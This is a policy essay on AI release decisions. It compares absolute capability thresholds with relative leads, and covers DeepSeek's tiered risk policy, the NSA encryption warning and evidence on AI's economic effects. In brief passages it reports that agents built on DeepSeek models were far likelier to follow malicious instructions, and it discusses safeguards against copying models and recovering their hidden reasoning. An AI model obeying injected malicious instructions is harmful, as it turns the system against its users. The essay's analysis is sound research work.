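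Hugging Face's experience supports a narrower conclusion than the letter draws. The company needed a model that would analyse an attack without refusing, not the best model for finding new flaws, and existing open models were good enough. A closed developer could have met the same need by relaxing its safeguards for verified defenders, and Anthropic plans to expand a programme that does this. But verified defenders still depend on the developer's approval and, since June, on the US government's. For defenders outside the United States, the advantage of an open model that is a few months old is that nobody can switch it off during an attack.

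### The December warning on encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Secretly knowing how to break a common encryption method would be worth more to a state than almost any software flaw, because the state could read messages from many systems without breaking into each one. Switching to a new method would also offer less protection than patching a software flaw, because the state could still decrypt any old messages it had stored.

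On 2 December 2026, the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption methods now in use. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that the agency said these discoveries, together with the existing worry about quantum computers, posed a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, and that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. That night, eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

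In a second, calmer official statement, the NSA and two other American cyber offices said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Straits Times' *'Do not ignore this'*. The two statements don't necessarily conflict, since a discovery could be serious in the long run without letting anyone break ordinary encryption today. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed on something important and could not yet give the details.

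Anthropic had announced a cryptographic discovery of its own two days earlier, concerning the newer, post-quantum methods. Both Anthropic and outside cryptographers saw little practical effect from it. Some cryptographers took the NSA's warning as a sign that officials knew of something worse. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Urge Companies to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic still recommended moving to post-quantum methods, but combining them with older ones and using systems that can switch quickly if a method fails.

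Moving to post-quantum encryption will take years. Cloudflare has moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027 (Das, 2026, *Big Tech's encryption alarm spurs reset calls amid rising AI security risks*). Britain's target for early migration is January 2031, though about 70% of its internet traffic already has post-quantum protection (The Korea Times, 2026, *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears*). If anyone can turn the undisclosed discoveries into a practical attack, whoever knows the details could have an advantage until others have finished migrating.

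The NSA gave up part of any such advantage by warning the public, because rival states now know to hurry. But the NSA and the companies withheld the details, so other governments have to guess which methods are weak. Anthropic made its discovery with unreleased Claude models, so a later decision to release or withhold them could not change who learned of the discovery first.

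## Absolute thresholds and relative leads

A method of breaking encryption endangers everyone who relies on that encryption, whether one government knows it or twenty do. But it gives a government an advantage over the others only while they don't have it. Similarly, the harm that attackers can do with an AI model depends mostly on how capable it is, while the power it confers depends mostly on who else has one as good. Developers' thresholds are based on how capable a model is, so they can take effect whether its developer is years ahead of everyone else or has no lead at all.

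### The two measures

Suppose a single score measured how good a model is at a certain kind of work. Let *c* be the score of the leader's best model, *r* the score of the best model anyone else has, and *T* a fixed threshold.

An absolute threshold tests whether a model's capability *c* is at least a set level *T* (*c* ≥ *T*). The result depends only on the model and the threshold, so a rival's release can't change it. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is absolute because it compares the help a model gives with the tools available in 2021, which is a fixed baseline.

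A relative lead is the difference *c* − *r*, or the number of months since the leader's own models scored *r*. Measuring it requires two models, and it can change overnight even if the leader's model stays the same. To measure a decisive advantage, *r* would have to represent what all rivals could do together, which no benchmark measures.

The two measures can move independently. If every developer's score rises by 10 points, all of them may pass *T* while the lead stays the same. If only the leader gains 10 points, its lead grows by 10 points, and every model may still be below *T*.

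Marginal risk is also relative, but it is the risk a new release adds beyond that of the best model attackers already have. A better closed model therefore doesn't reduce the release's marginal risk if few attackers can use that model.

### What misuse harm depends on

An attacker succeeds if his model is good enough for the task and the target's defences don't stop him. If a published model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the existence of a better model elsewhere does not protect the victims. Harm rises with the ability of the attacker's model and falls with better vaccines, patches and policing. The leading developer's margin over the runner-up does not directly affect any of these.

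A relative lead can reduce harm indirectly if the leading developer uses it for defence, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, and the fixes reach people in time.

A six-month lead over attackers could be very useful for defending against computer viruses but nearly useless against biological ones. A finished software patch costs almost nothing to copy, while a vaccine has to be tested and manufactured even if a model designs it in an afternoon. For biological weapons, the absolute capability of published models is therefore almost all that matters.

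### What an advantage depends on

An advantage is relative by definition, so it seems that who gains power should depend on the gap between models' capabilities, not on their absolute level.

Two thought experiments test this. In the first, everyone receives the same highly capable model on the same day. If the model can help with weapons, this is about the worst case for misuse, because every attacker has it and no defender has had a head start. But nobody has a lead, so nobody should gain power.

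A better model can increase the lead of a firm with more chips, even when its rival uses the same model. Suppose two firms each have 100 staff, but one owns 10,000 chips and the other 100, and each chip runs one AI agent. If an agent does 1% of a worker's job, the first firm has the equivalent of 200 workers and the second 101, a ratio of about two. If an agent does a whole worker's job, the figures are 10,100 and 200, and the ratio is about 50. As models improve further, the ratio approaches 100, which is the ratio of the firms' chips.

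Identical models can also shift power between people who run AI and people who don't. A government that replaces its soldiers with machines gains power over its own citizens even if every other government has done the same. This requires a model good enough to replace soldiers, but not a lead over other developers.

In the second thought experiment, one firm is a year ahead of everyone else with a model that cannot help with any weapon. The model crosses no threshold for biological, chemical or cyber attack, so misuse rules would let the firm publish the weights or keep them. Whether the firm gains power depends on how good the model is at other work. If the model can finish eight-minute tasks and rival models can finish one-minute tasks, a year's lead gives the firm little power. If it can finish eight-week tasks and rival models can finish one-week tasks, the firm can give its model whole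 projects that its rivals have to divide up and supervise.

The absolute level therefore matters for power too, because it determines how much advantage a given lead gives. It may also determine whether the lead lasts. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a leader pulls away from a follower with equal resources only once AI speeds up AI research strongly enough. That point is an absolute threshold for power, although none of the four American frameworks includes it in this form. A weaker version of the original claim still holds. At any given level of capability, and with similar resources, a larger gap gives a larger advantage.

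### The arithmetic of a lag

Time horizons make it possible to put numbers on the gap. Suppose the leader's time horizon doubles every *d* months and the follower is *L* months behind on the same path. Then

leader's horizon ÷ follower's horizon = 2^(*L*/*d*)

The ratio between the leader's horizon and the follower's does not depend on how long the horizons are. With a four-month lag and a doubling time of four months, the leader's horizon is always twice the follower's. If the leader can do two-hour tasks, the follower can do one-hour tasks. Two years and six doublings later, the leader can do 128-hour tasks and the follower can do 64-hour tasks.

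The leader's advantage can change even when the ratio stays constant. The difference has grown from one hour to 64 hours, and if a valuable job takes 100 hours and can't be divided, only the leader can automate it. Four months later the follower can automate it too, but by then the leader can automate longer jobs.

If developers stop publishing weights for a year while closed models keep improving, the best published model goes from four months behind the leader to 16 months behind. The leader's horizon doubles three more times that year, which makes it 16 times as long as the published model's. For example, horizons of two hours and one hour become 16 hours and one hour.

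This result depends heavily on the doubling time. AISI's two estimates for cyber tasks, 4.7 months and an older one of eight months, give smaller ratios. The table also includes a seven-month lag, the upper end of the current range for published models. That lag grows to 19 months after a year without publication.

| Doubling time | 4-month lag | After a year without publication | 7-month lag | After a year without publication |
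|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.0 | 16 | 3.4 | 27 |
| 4.7 months | 1.8 | 11 | 2.8 | 16 |
| 8 months | 1.4 | 4 | 1.8 | 5 |

The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year, so a lag of four months is about five points and a lag of 16 months is 19 to 20. Over the same year, the gap on the index therefore becomes four times as large, while the ratio of the horizons becomes eight times as large. The results differ because steady progress adds points to the index but multiplies the horizon.

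By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, one index point is worth 16% to 35% more computing power. The leader's better model is therefore worth having two to four and a half times as many chips at the start of the year, and between 16 and 400 times as many at the end. That range is too wide to be of much use as a forecast, but it shows how much a modest disagreement about the value of each point matters once the gap reaches 20 points.

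Time horizons also have limits. They depend on estimates of how long skilled people would take, and on whether the tester requires success 50% or 80% of the time. The tasks usually have a clear goal that a computer can check, unlike much of the work in a ministry or a company. Tests also run out of long tasks, as AISI's did with Mythos Preview. If a published model could do ten-hour tasks and a closed one 160-hour tasks, such a test would place both near the top of its scale and miss most of the gap.

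### What happens when followers can't follow

The calculation also assumes that the leader's decisions don't affect how fast the follower improves. The ChinaTalk newsletter's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives good reasons to doubt this. Chinese developers, who publish most of the strongest open weights, learn much from American models. They train on the models' outputs, copy methods that have already worked, and buy specialised training data at a discount a few months after American companies do.

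It estimates that Chinese developers are now six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. The larger figure is based on computing power. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much as the leading Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. Calculations by IFP, a research group, suggest that training on American outputs closes about half of that gap. ChinaTalk calls the supporting evidence useful but scarce. If horizons double every four months, losing all this help would raise the ratio of American to Chinese horizons from about 3 to about 10, even if Chinese developers kept publishing everything they made.

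American companies are trying to make their models harder to copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the amount of data that copiers can collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects people to find ways around them. OpenAI reports that testers who try to recover its models' hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. But the companies can't easily hide what a coding agent does when it edits files and runs tests on a customer's own computer. So copying may remain easiest in software work, which is also the core of AI research.

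A company that holds its best model back longer also gives followers less to learn from. According to ChinaTalk, this would probably preserve the real gap and might widen it. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the measured seven-month lag because American companies often use their best models internally before release. Suppose these companies held each model for another six months, and Chinese developers fell six months further behind as a result. Outsiders comparing released models would still measure a seven-month lag, but the real gap would have grown from about nine months to 15.

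The gap grows more slowly if the leaders pause training. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January for safety reasons, and that OpenAI has paused some internal training. If every leading company lost two months of progress this way while publication was stopped, the ratio after a year would be about 11 instead of 16. The lag in calendar months would be the same in both cases, because it measures only the age of the matching closed model, not the progress made since.

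A rule that stops publication at a fixed level caps how dangerous published models can be, but closed models' lead over them grows for as long as closed models improve. If a rule instead let developers publish whatever the leaders had four months ago, the lead would stay constant, but the danger of published models would be limited only by how dangerous the leading models become.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

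In December 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek adopted a rule that combines the two approaches. It had earlier said, in an undated description of its models, that it published all their weights under a licence that lets anyone download and use them. Under its new risk policy, a 12-page summary of which it released on 3 December, some models may stay private.

DeepSeek's AI risk management policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, DeepSeek places each new model in one of three tiers in each of these four areas. It uses two reference sets, one of open-weight models and one of frontier models. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), the frontier models are those available "under controlled channels", meaning through a website or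 an API.

| Tier | The model's ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | DeepSeek completes a red-line analysis, takes strict precautions, considers a staged release and gets its ethics committee's approval |
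| L3 | At or above the frontier | The red-line analysis shows a documented safety margin, and the ethics committee approves |

A red-line analysis uses current research to judge how close the remaining risk comes to an absolute limit that DeepSeek will not cross. The tiers are relative, so a model's rank against other models determines how closely DeepSeek examines its risk.

DeepSeek reviews publication of a model's weights separately from access through its website and API. 刘 explains that DeepSeek tests every model it means to publish without the filters that protect its own service, because those filters aren't released with the weights. For L2 models, it gives priority to precautions that still work after release. These rules are sensible for open weights, and they allow DeepSeek to sell access to a model while keeping its weights private. Its best models could then become closed, as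 OpenAI's are.

Comparing two models on the same benchmark is quick, whereas finding out whether a novice could make a weapon takes months of laboratory work. By comparing the models first, a small company can reserve this work for models that would give attackers something new.

An L1 model gets less scrutiny even if it is harmful in absolute terms. Suppose GLM-5.3 is the strongest published model for cyberattacks. A slightly weaker DeepSeek model would be L1 in that area and require no red-line analysis, even though Anthropic's researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 considerably increases what attackers can do. 程 reports that DeepSeek's risk estimates include a model's cumulative contribution as well as its marginal one, which could reveal harm that builds up over many small releases. How much this helps depends on whether anyone acts on the cumulative figure when the marginal one is close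 to zero.

The tiers also affect the counterweight argument, because DeepSeek's scrutiny is strictest for the releases that would do most to reduce the leaders' advantage. An L1 model is weaker than the best published model in a given risk area, so releasing it doesn't advance published models there. An L2 release brings them closer to the frontier, and an L3 release closes the gap. If every developer of open weights published only L1 models, published models would never improve in the four areas.

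However, the comparison covers only those four areas. A model that was the best in the world at accounting or drug design could still be L1 in all of them, and DeepSeek could publish it under its lightest rules. AI research has no separate category, though a model's ability to improve itself might be covered under loss of control. But a model that is excellent at writing software is usually good at attacking it too, so a model that confers power is likely to reach L2 through its cyber abilities.

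The ethics committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members, from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global reports that the committee may also invite outside experts. No outsider has to agree to a release, so much depends on how DeepSeek draws its red lines. 程 lists measuring the safety margin among the problems that the whole industry has yet to solve.

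### When the frontier moves

An unchanged model can move from one tier to another because the reference models change. DeepSeek compares models on like-for-like benchmarks, according to IT之家, a Chinese technology news site. Suppose a DeepSeek model scores 100 on a cyber benchmark on which the best published model scores 95 and the best closed model also scores 100. The DeepSeek model is L3. A month later, an American company starts selling a model that scores 110, and the DeepSeek model falls to L2. Then Moonshot publishes one that scores 102, and the DeepSeek model falls to L1, although it would help an attacker as much as before.

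The later move is reasonable because once Moonshot's model is available to everyone, DeepSeek's weaker one adds little marginal risk. The first move, from L3 to L2, lacks this justification. The American model is closed, and its owner can refuse dangerous requests, so attackers gain little from its existence. The only change is that DeepSeek is further behind the leader. The red-line analysis still applies at L2, but L2 does not explicitly require a documented safety margin.

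The further closed models pull ahead of published ones, the more DeepSeek can improve its models and still publish them without meeting its strictest condition. On some measures of cyber ability, published models trail by six or seven months, so DeepSeek could improve on the best open model several times within L2. If published models trailed by only a few weeks, almost any improvement would put a new model at the frontier, in L3.

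If American companies stopped improving their models for six months while DeepSeek kept training, DeepSeek's next model might well reach the frontier and become L3. DeepSeek's own policy would then make the model harder to publish. I expect this to slow DeepSeek's publishing more than its research, since the policy places no comparable limit on internal use.

It is also unclear which models count as the frontier. If the reference set includes only models that DeepSeek can reach through ordinary services, it excludes any model that OpenAI has held back. Safeguards also distort the comparison. The version of GPT-6 Astra available to ordinary customers refuses advanced cyber requests, so it could score below its real ability, and a DeepSeek model tested without filters would then seem closer to the frontier than it was. That error would make DeepSeek more careful, but the tiers would partly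 reflect other companies' safeguards.

### The case for absolute lines

In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) argues that the American government should stop judging Chinese models mainly by how far behind they are. Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser on AI, works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. His June report describes models from seven Chinese developers as a threat to American security in absolute terms. For example, he argues that a model that conducted a cyber campaign by itself, suppressed dissent on a large scale, or locked developing countries into Chinese infrastructure would threaten the United States whether or not an American model was better.

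He also thinks rankings lead to bad policy. Officials become complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks, and either way they don't learn whether a particular model can attack a power grid. This criticism also applies to DeepSeek's tiers, since a model's rank does not show what it can do.

Remler's three examples support his argument to different degrees. The cyber campaign fits it best, though, as noted earlier, a better model in defenders' hands may reduce the damage. The suppression of dissent also fits, and is an example of power rather than ordinary misuse. A police state that reads everyone's messages needs only a good enough model, and it makes no difference to the people it watches that an American company has a better one.

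Dependence on Chinese infrastructure fits an absolute threshold less well, because a ministry in a developing country compares the price and quality of the systems on offer. Chinese models can win such contracts while trailing the American ones, because they are cheap and good enough. But a better American model that was just as cheap and free to download would win some of those contracts back. The military balance, which Remler also discusses, is more clearly relative, since the same Chinese system matters less in a conflict over Taiwan if the American one is much stronger.

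Some of his own evidence is comparative. He cites CAISI's September 2025 finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. This compares safeguards rather than capability. A rate for each model would fit his argument better, since 12 times a tiny rate may still be tiny.

Remler recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each important Chinese release. By June the department had published only three, all weeks or months late. Faster assessments would help defenders prepare, but they could not undo a release, because people would have copied the weights within hours. An absolute threshold is much more useful to a developer that can still keep a model private than to a foreign government that learns about the model after its release.

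In his report, he also disputes the assumption that sharing a model means sharing power. He argues that the Chinese Communist Party spreads AI widely because its control over companies is secure, and that the spread of Chinese models extends the party's reach by making other countries depend on them. The claim about dependence is weaker when a model's weights are published, since a country that has downloaded the model can keep it, modify it and run it on its own machines. But the country would still depend on Chinese developers for the next version, and perhaps for people who can maintain the system.

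### Clauses that depend on rivals

The American frameworks rely mainly on absolute thresholds but contain relative exceptions. When OpenAI uses its exception for rivals' releases, the threshold doesn't move and a High model stays High, but what OpenAI must do about it changes. DeepSeek works in the opposite order, starting with a comparison and then looking at the danger.

Either order can be defended for a single company. If a dangerous ability is already freely available, a careful developer that withholds it loses customers and protects almost nobody. The trouble comes when several companies' rules refer to one another. Imagine the following sequence:

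1. OpenAI starts selling a stronger closed model with heavy safeguards, which raises the frontier.
2. A DeepSeek model that would have been L3 in cyber is now L2. The ethics committee approves it, and DeepSeek publishes the weights.
3. OpenAI has an older model of about the same ability. A comparable system with weaker safeguards is now public, so OpenAI may relax its protections for that model.
4. DeepSeek's release has also raised the level of the best open-weight model. Any weaker model is now L1, and DeepSeek can publish it without a red-line analysis.

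Each company has followed its own rules, and attackers can now do more. OpenAI must still be more protective than the rival and avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, but both conditions are judged against a world in which the rival's model is already public. The only fixed limit in the sequence is DeepSeek's red line at the second step, so the safety of the whole sequence depends on the judgement of one company's committee.

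The same sequence looks better for the balance of power, because publication continues, the lag stays bounded, and no company gets far ahead of the models everyone else can download.

Google DeepMind's clause gives the company more discretion than OpenAI's does. A company could use that discretion to keep published models close to the frontier if it cared about concentration of power, or to protect its market share if it didn't.

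Anthropic's clause works in the other direction, since it commits to delaying a highly capable model only while the company is clearly ahead. But Anthropic could also end the delay while still ahead by making a strong case that it had contained catastrophic risk.

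## Why economic and strategic advantage is hard to measure before release

OpenAI, DeepSeek and the other developers base their release decisions largely on test scores, which they can collect before outsiders have used the model. An advantage over rivals comes much later. Suppose a model gets 90% of the tasks right in an accounting test. Its owner gains power from this only if accountants use the model for real work, their firms reorganise to use the time saved, the firms then produce more or charge less, and competitors can't do the same. The gain can shrink at every step, and the developer can observe little of this before release.

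| Step | What the developer can observe before release | What it can't observe |
|---|---|---|
| Success on test tasks | Scores, costs and errors | Performance on work that nobody has turned into a test |
| Use in real work | Its own staff and a few early customers | How well most people will use the model, and for what |
| Reorganisation of firms | Changes in its own teams | How other firms will change jobs and procedures, often over years |
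| Output | Its own code, research and products | What other firms will make with the model, and whether anyone will want it |
| Market or state power | Its own revenue, staff and chips | Rivals' private models, and how rivals and governments will respond |

A developer's researchers may use a new model in their own work for weeks before customers get it, so the developer can learn more about the advantage it gives in AI research than in banking or war.

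### From test tasks to real work

In a trial that METR (2026) has since repeated, 16 experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects in the first half of 2025, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The best models of the time could finish about half of the tasks in METR's tests that take a skilled person an hour, so the tests would have led people to expect AI to save time. The developers believed it had, and on average they overestimated its effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

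Trials of an older and weaker kind of tool had found the opposite. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined experiments on 4,867 developers at three large companies and found that access to AI code completion increased completed tasks by 26%. Judged by capability alone, the newer tools should have helped more. Differences in the people and projects probably explain much of the gap, since less experienced developers gained more from code completion, while METR had recruited experts. Fortune reports that METR's researchers have avoided sweeping conclusions because their sample was small and specialised and the tools were new to the participants.

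METR began the second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but neither result rules out a small slowdown. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, and one developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. METR thinks AI now helps more than in early 2025 but can't tell how much more. This kind of comparison gets harder as a tool improves, because fewer people are willing to work without it.

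Researchers can also ask people how much AI helps them. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. The gains in speed and value differ because AI changes what people choose to do. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the dashboard adds little to the project.

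Even the figures for value may be too high. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

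### From more code to more software

Code is useful only when it becomes part of software people can run. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today use it privately. The table shows the effects of two kinds of tool 21 to 30 weeks after adoption: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, and interactive agents, which write and edit code alongside the developer.

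| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases (finished versions) | +10% | +20% |

Using both of these tools along with autonomous agents increased developers' commits by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. The release figure excludes any effect of autonomous agents, which can't publish releases themselves.

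Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They fit it to the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. If human effort stays the same, their figures imply

*n* = (0.75 × *p*^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

where *p* is the output of one stage as a multiple of its old level, and *n* is the output of the next stage, measured the same way. The exponent of −3 comes from an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra AI output is a poor replacement for human effort.

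Getting from lines of code to releases takes five applications of the formula. If developers write 3.28 times as much code, as they did with autocomplete, releases rise by about 9%. Even with unlimited code, releases rise by less than 10%, because the same people have to check, combine and publish it. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised, but it shows why a better score can matter so little. A company could make its AI model ten times better at writing code with almost no effect on releases, while a slightly better model that could also take over the checking might have a large effect. The average score on a coding test would barely distinguish the two AI models.

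The researchers also looked at four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. New apps have become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. If only one company had good coding agents, it might win users from competitors by releasing many new products, but when every company has them, the new products mostly compete for the same users.

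Developers in the study chose when to adopt AI, and some may have done so because they were about to get busier. Adopting Docker, a tool with no AI in it, was followed by a lasting 23% rise in commits, so part of the measured effect of AI may have the same cause. The data also exclude most software that companies build for their own use, which is the kind someone trying to gain an advantage might use AI to build.

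### What one company had to change

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal records of a company that sells software to other businesses. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year.

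The company almost exactly met its target. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%, but two stricter methods put the average gain after adoption at 14% and 18%, and chance could explain either figure.

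The typical pull request nearly doubled in length, so the developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the company had to change how it checked code. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, but He and colleagues could not measure slower damage, such as code becoming hard to maintain, or how much the extra code was worth.

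Much of this would be hard to predict by testing the models. AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on the company's main AI tool rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. The company did not limit this spending, and He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

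Most of the gain also took time to appear. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and had roughly doubled after nine months. He and colleagues think practice explains much of this growth, though they can't separate its effect from that of improvements in the models. Demirer and colleagues think better models are the more likely explanation. They followed people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks and found that its effect rose sharply only when Anthropic released a much stronger model, Opus 4.5.

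Capability tests before release are a reasonable guide to later gains if better models explain the growth. But if practice explains it, a test on the day of release misses most of the gain, and a company that keeps a model private for nine months could become skilled at using it before anyone else starts.

### From output to profit

A firm can produce more without earning more. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people at companies of all sizes, conducted in May and June 2026. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* notes that respondents came from 97 countries and that McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of the world economy. Of those who used AI in their own jobs, 80% said it had made them more productive, but only 37% of respondents said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating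 profit, about the same as a year earlier.

People tend to exaggerate how much AI helps them, as METR's trial showed, so the real gap may be smaller. The question about profit can also miss growth, since a company whose gain from AI rose from 1% of profit to 4% would answer yes in both years. But the share of companies that attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its impact significant also stayed the same, at about 6%. Competition might explain some of this, because if every firm in an industry cuts its costs, customers may get the benefit as lower prices.

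Nearly three quarters of the respondents in that 6% said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the others. The redesign may have caused the profits, or profitable firms may find it easier to redesign their work. McKinsey sells advice on such changes, which is a reason for caution about the first explanation.

Large companies are also adopting agents faster than small ones. The share of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that were deploying agents widely rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of smaller companies stayed at 22%. Both groups could buy much the same models and download the same published ones. Large organisations may therefore gain more from good models even if everyone has access to them. That would weaken the counterweight argument, and no test of a model's weights would reveal it.

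### What existing tests would have predicted

Several groups have built tests that are closer to real work than exam questions are. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, such as designing a product or analysing data, most of which freelancers had already completed for pay. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

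That result would have suggested that AI had almost no effect on work. But six months later, the company that He and colleagues studied had doubled its pull requests. The index gives no credit for a project that AI does 80% of and a person finishes, although people often use AI that way. It also leaves out projects that require talking to a client, as well as some programming that would be hard to judge on a web page. The index is a better measure of whether AI can replace a freelancer than of whether AI can help one work faster.

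OpenAI's GDPval would have led to the opposite mistake. In this test, experts compare a model's work with a professional's on tasks from many occupations. Mazeika and colleagues say its results show models near human parity on tasks such as writing, web search and administrative work. If that meant AI could do those people's jobs, firms should have started to need far fewer of them. In McKinsey's survey, only 14% of respondents at organisations using AI said it had contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year. A year earlier, 32% had expected it to. Brand and Burnham (2026) explain in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that high scores on either test would not mean AI could do a whole job, because the tasks are well defined and come with most of the information needed, whereas much professional work consists of finding out what the task is.

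Models also score higher on a newer test, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, than on the Remote Labor Index. The newer test covers 122 long professional tasks with outcomes that testers can check. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% of them, while the best result reported on the Remote Labor Index is 15.8%. The difference comes partly from newer models and partly from the choice of tasks. The published model Kimi K3.1 Pro passes 43.4%, just three tasks fewer than Gemini. This small gap is encouraging for the balance of power, but a company can still get a decisive lead from the few tasks that only its model can do, or from running many more copies.

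METR's time horizons have a more natural unit, because people can picture a task that takes two hours. But METR's tasks, like those of GDPval, are tidier than most work. In early 2025, METR found that AI slowed down developers working on large projects they already knew well, so a horizon of about an hour can mean little for that kind of work. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't yet measure whether a model could take over projects that last weeks, which is where a company would gain most.

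Epoch AI's capabilities index doesn't have this ceiling, because it combines many tests and can add harder ones. It helps estimate how many months published models lag, but its points don't convert to a fixed number of hours or amount of money. At its usual rate, the best score would have risen by roughly 13 points between McKinsey's last two surveys, while the share of respondents who saw any effect on profit stayed the same. An analyst who expected profits to follow the index would have overestimated them that year, and could underestimate them later if models learn to do a step that has been holding up all the others.

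### Tools that arrive after the model

A developer tests a model together with scaffolding, the software that gives the model tools and memory and lets it check its own work. People keep improving the scaffolding after release, so the same weights can do more a year later.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index and Fable 5 completed 15.8%. The previous best was about 4%. The Center ran the newer models with stronger scaffolding, so some of the improvement may have come from the software around them. A developer that had tested a model with last year's scaffolding would have underestimated what the model could do.

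A developer's score for its model can understate or overstate what outsiders can do with the published weights. Outsiders can build better tools or train the model further, and get more from it than the developer did. But the developer may have excellent tools that it doesn't publish with the weights. In that case, the score overstates what a small company can do with the model, and so overstates how much the release narrows the gap between that company and the developer.

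### Why strategic advantage is harder still

Advantage is relative, so measuring it would require information about rivals even if a developer knew exactly what a model added to its own output. METR could only place Anthropic's speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Suppose an equally careful investigation gave the same range for OpenAI. The estimates would be identical, but either company's speed-up could be as much as 2.3 times the other's. METR also had Anthropic's cooperation, which developers can't expect from competitors or governments from hostile states.

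The advantage a model gives also depends on how rivals respond, and a developer can't observe their responses before release because the release is often what provokes them. If a company uses a new model to undercut its competitors, they may buy a similar model, copy the company's methods or complain to a competition authority. If an army deploys AI drones, its enemy will look for ways to jam them. Some of these responses will fail, and others will make the advantage disappear within weeks.

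Control of computing power can change too. A company that rents its chips depends on their owner, who depends on the government of the country where the data centre stands. After the US government's June order, Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to two models, although the models' abilities had not changed. A state could also take over a company's data centres in a crisis and gain whatever advantage the models conferred, and even the best test of the weights could not measure how likely that is.

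### Misuse is hard to measure too

Someone could object that the same measurement problems apply to misuse. Developers test whether a model can explain how to grow a virus, but a real attack also requires skill, equipment, money, secrecy and a wish to kill. If developers can set misuse thresholds even though their tests leave out these factors, difficulty of measurement doesn't justify having no thresholds for capabilities that confer power.

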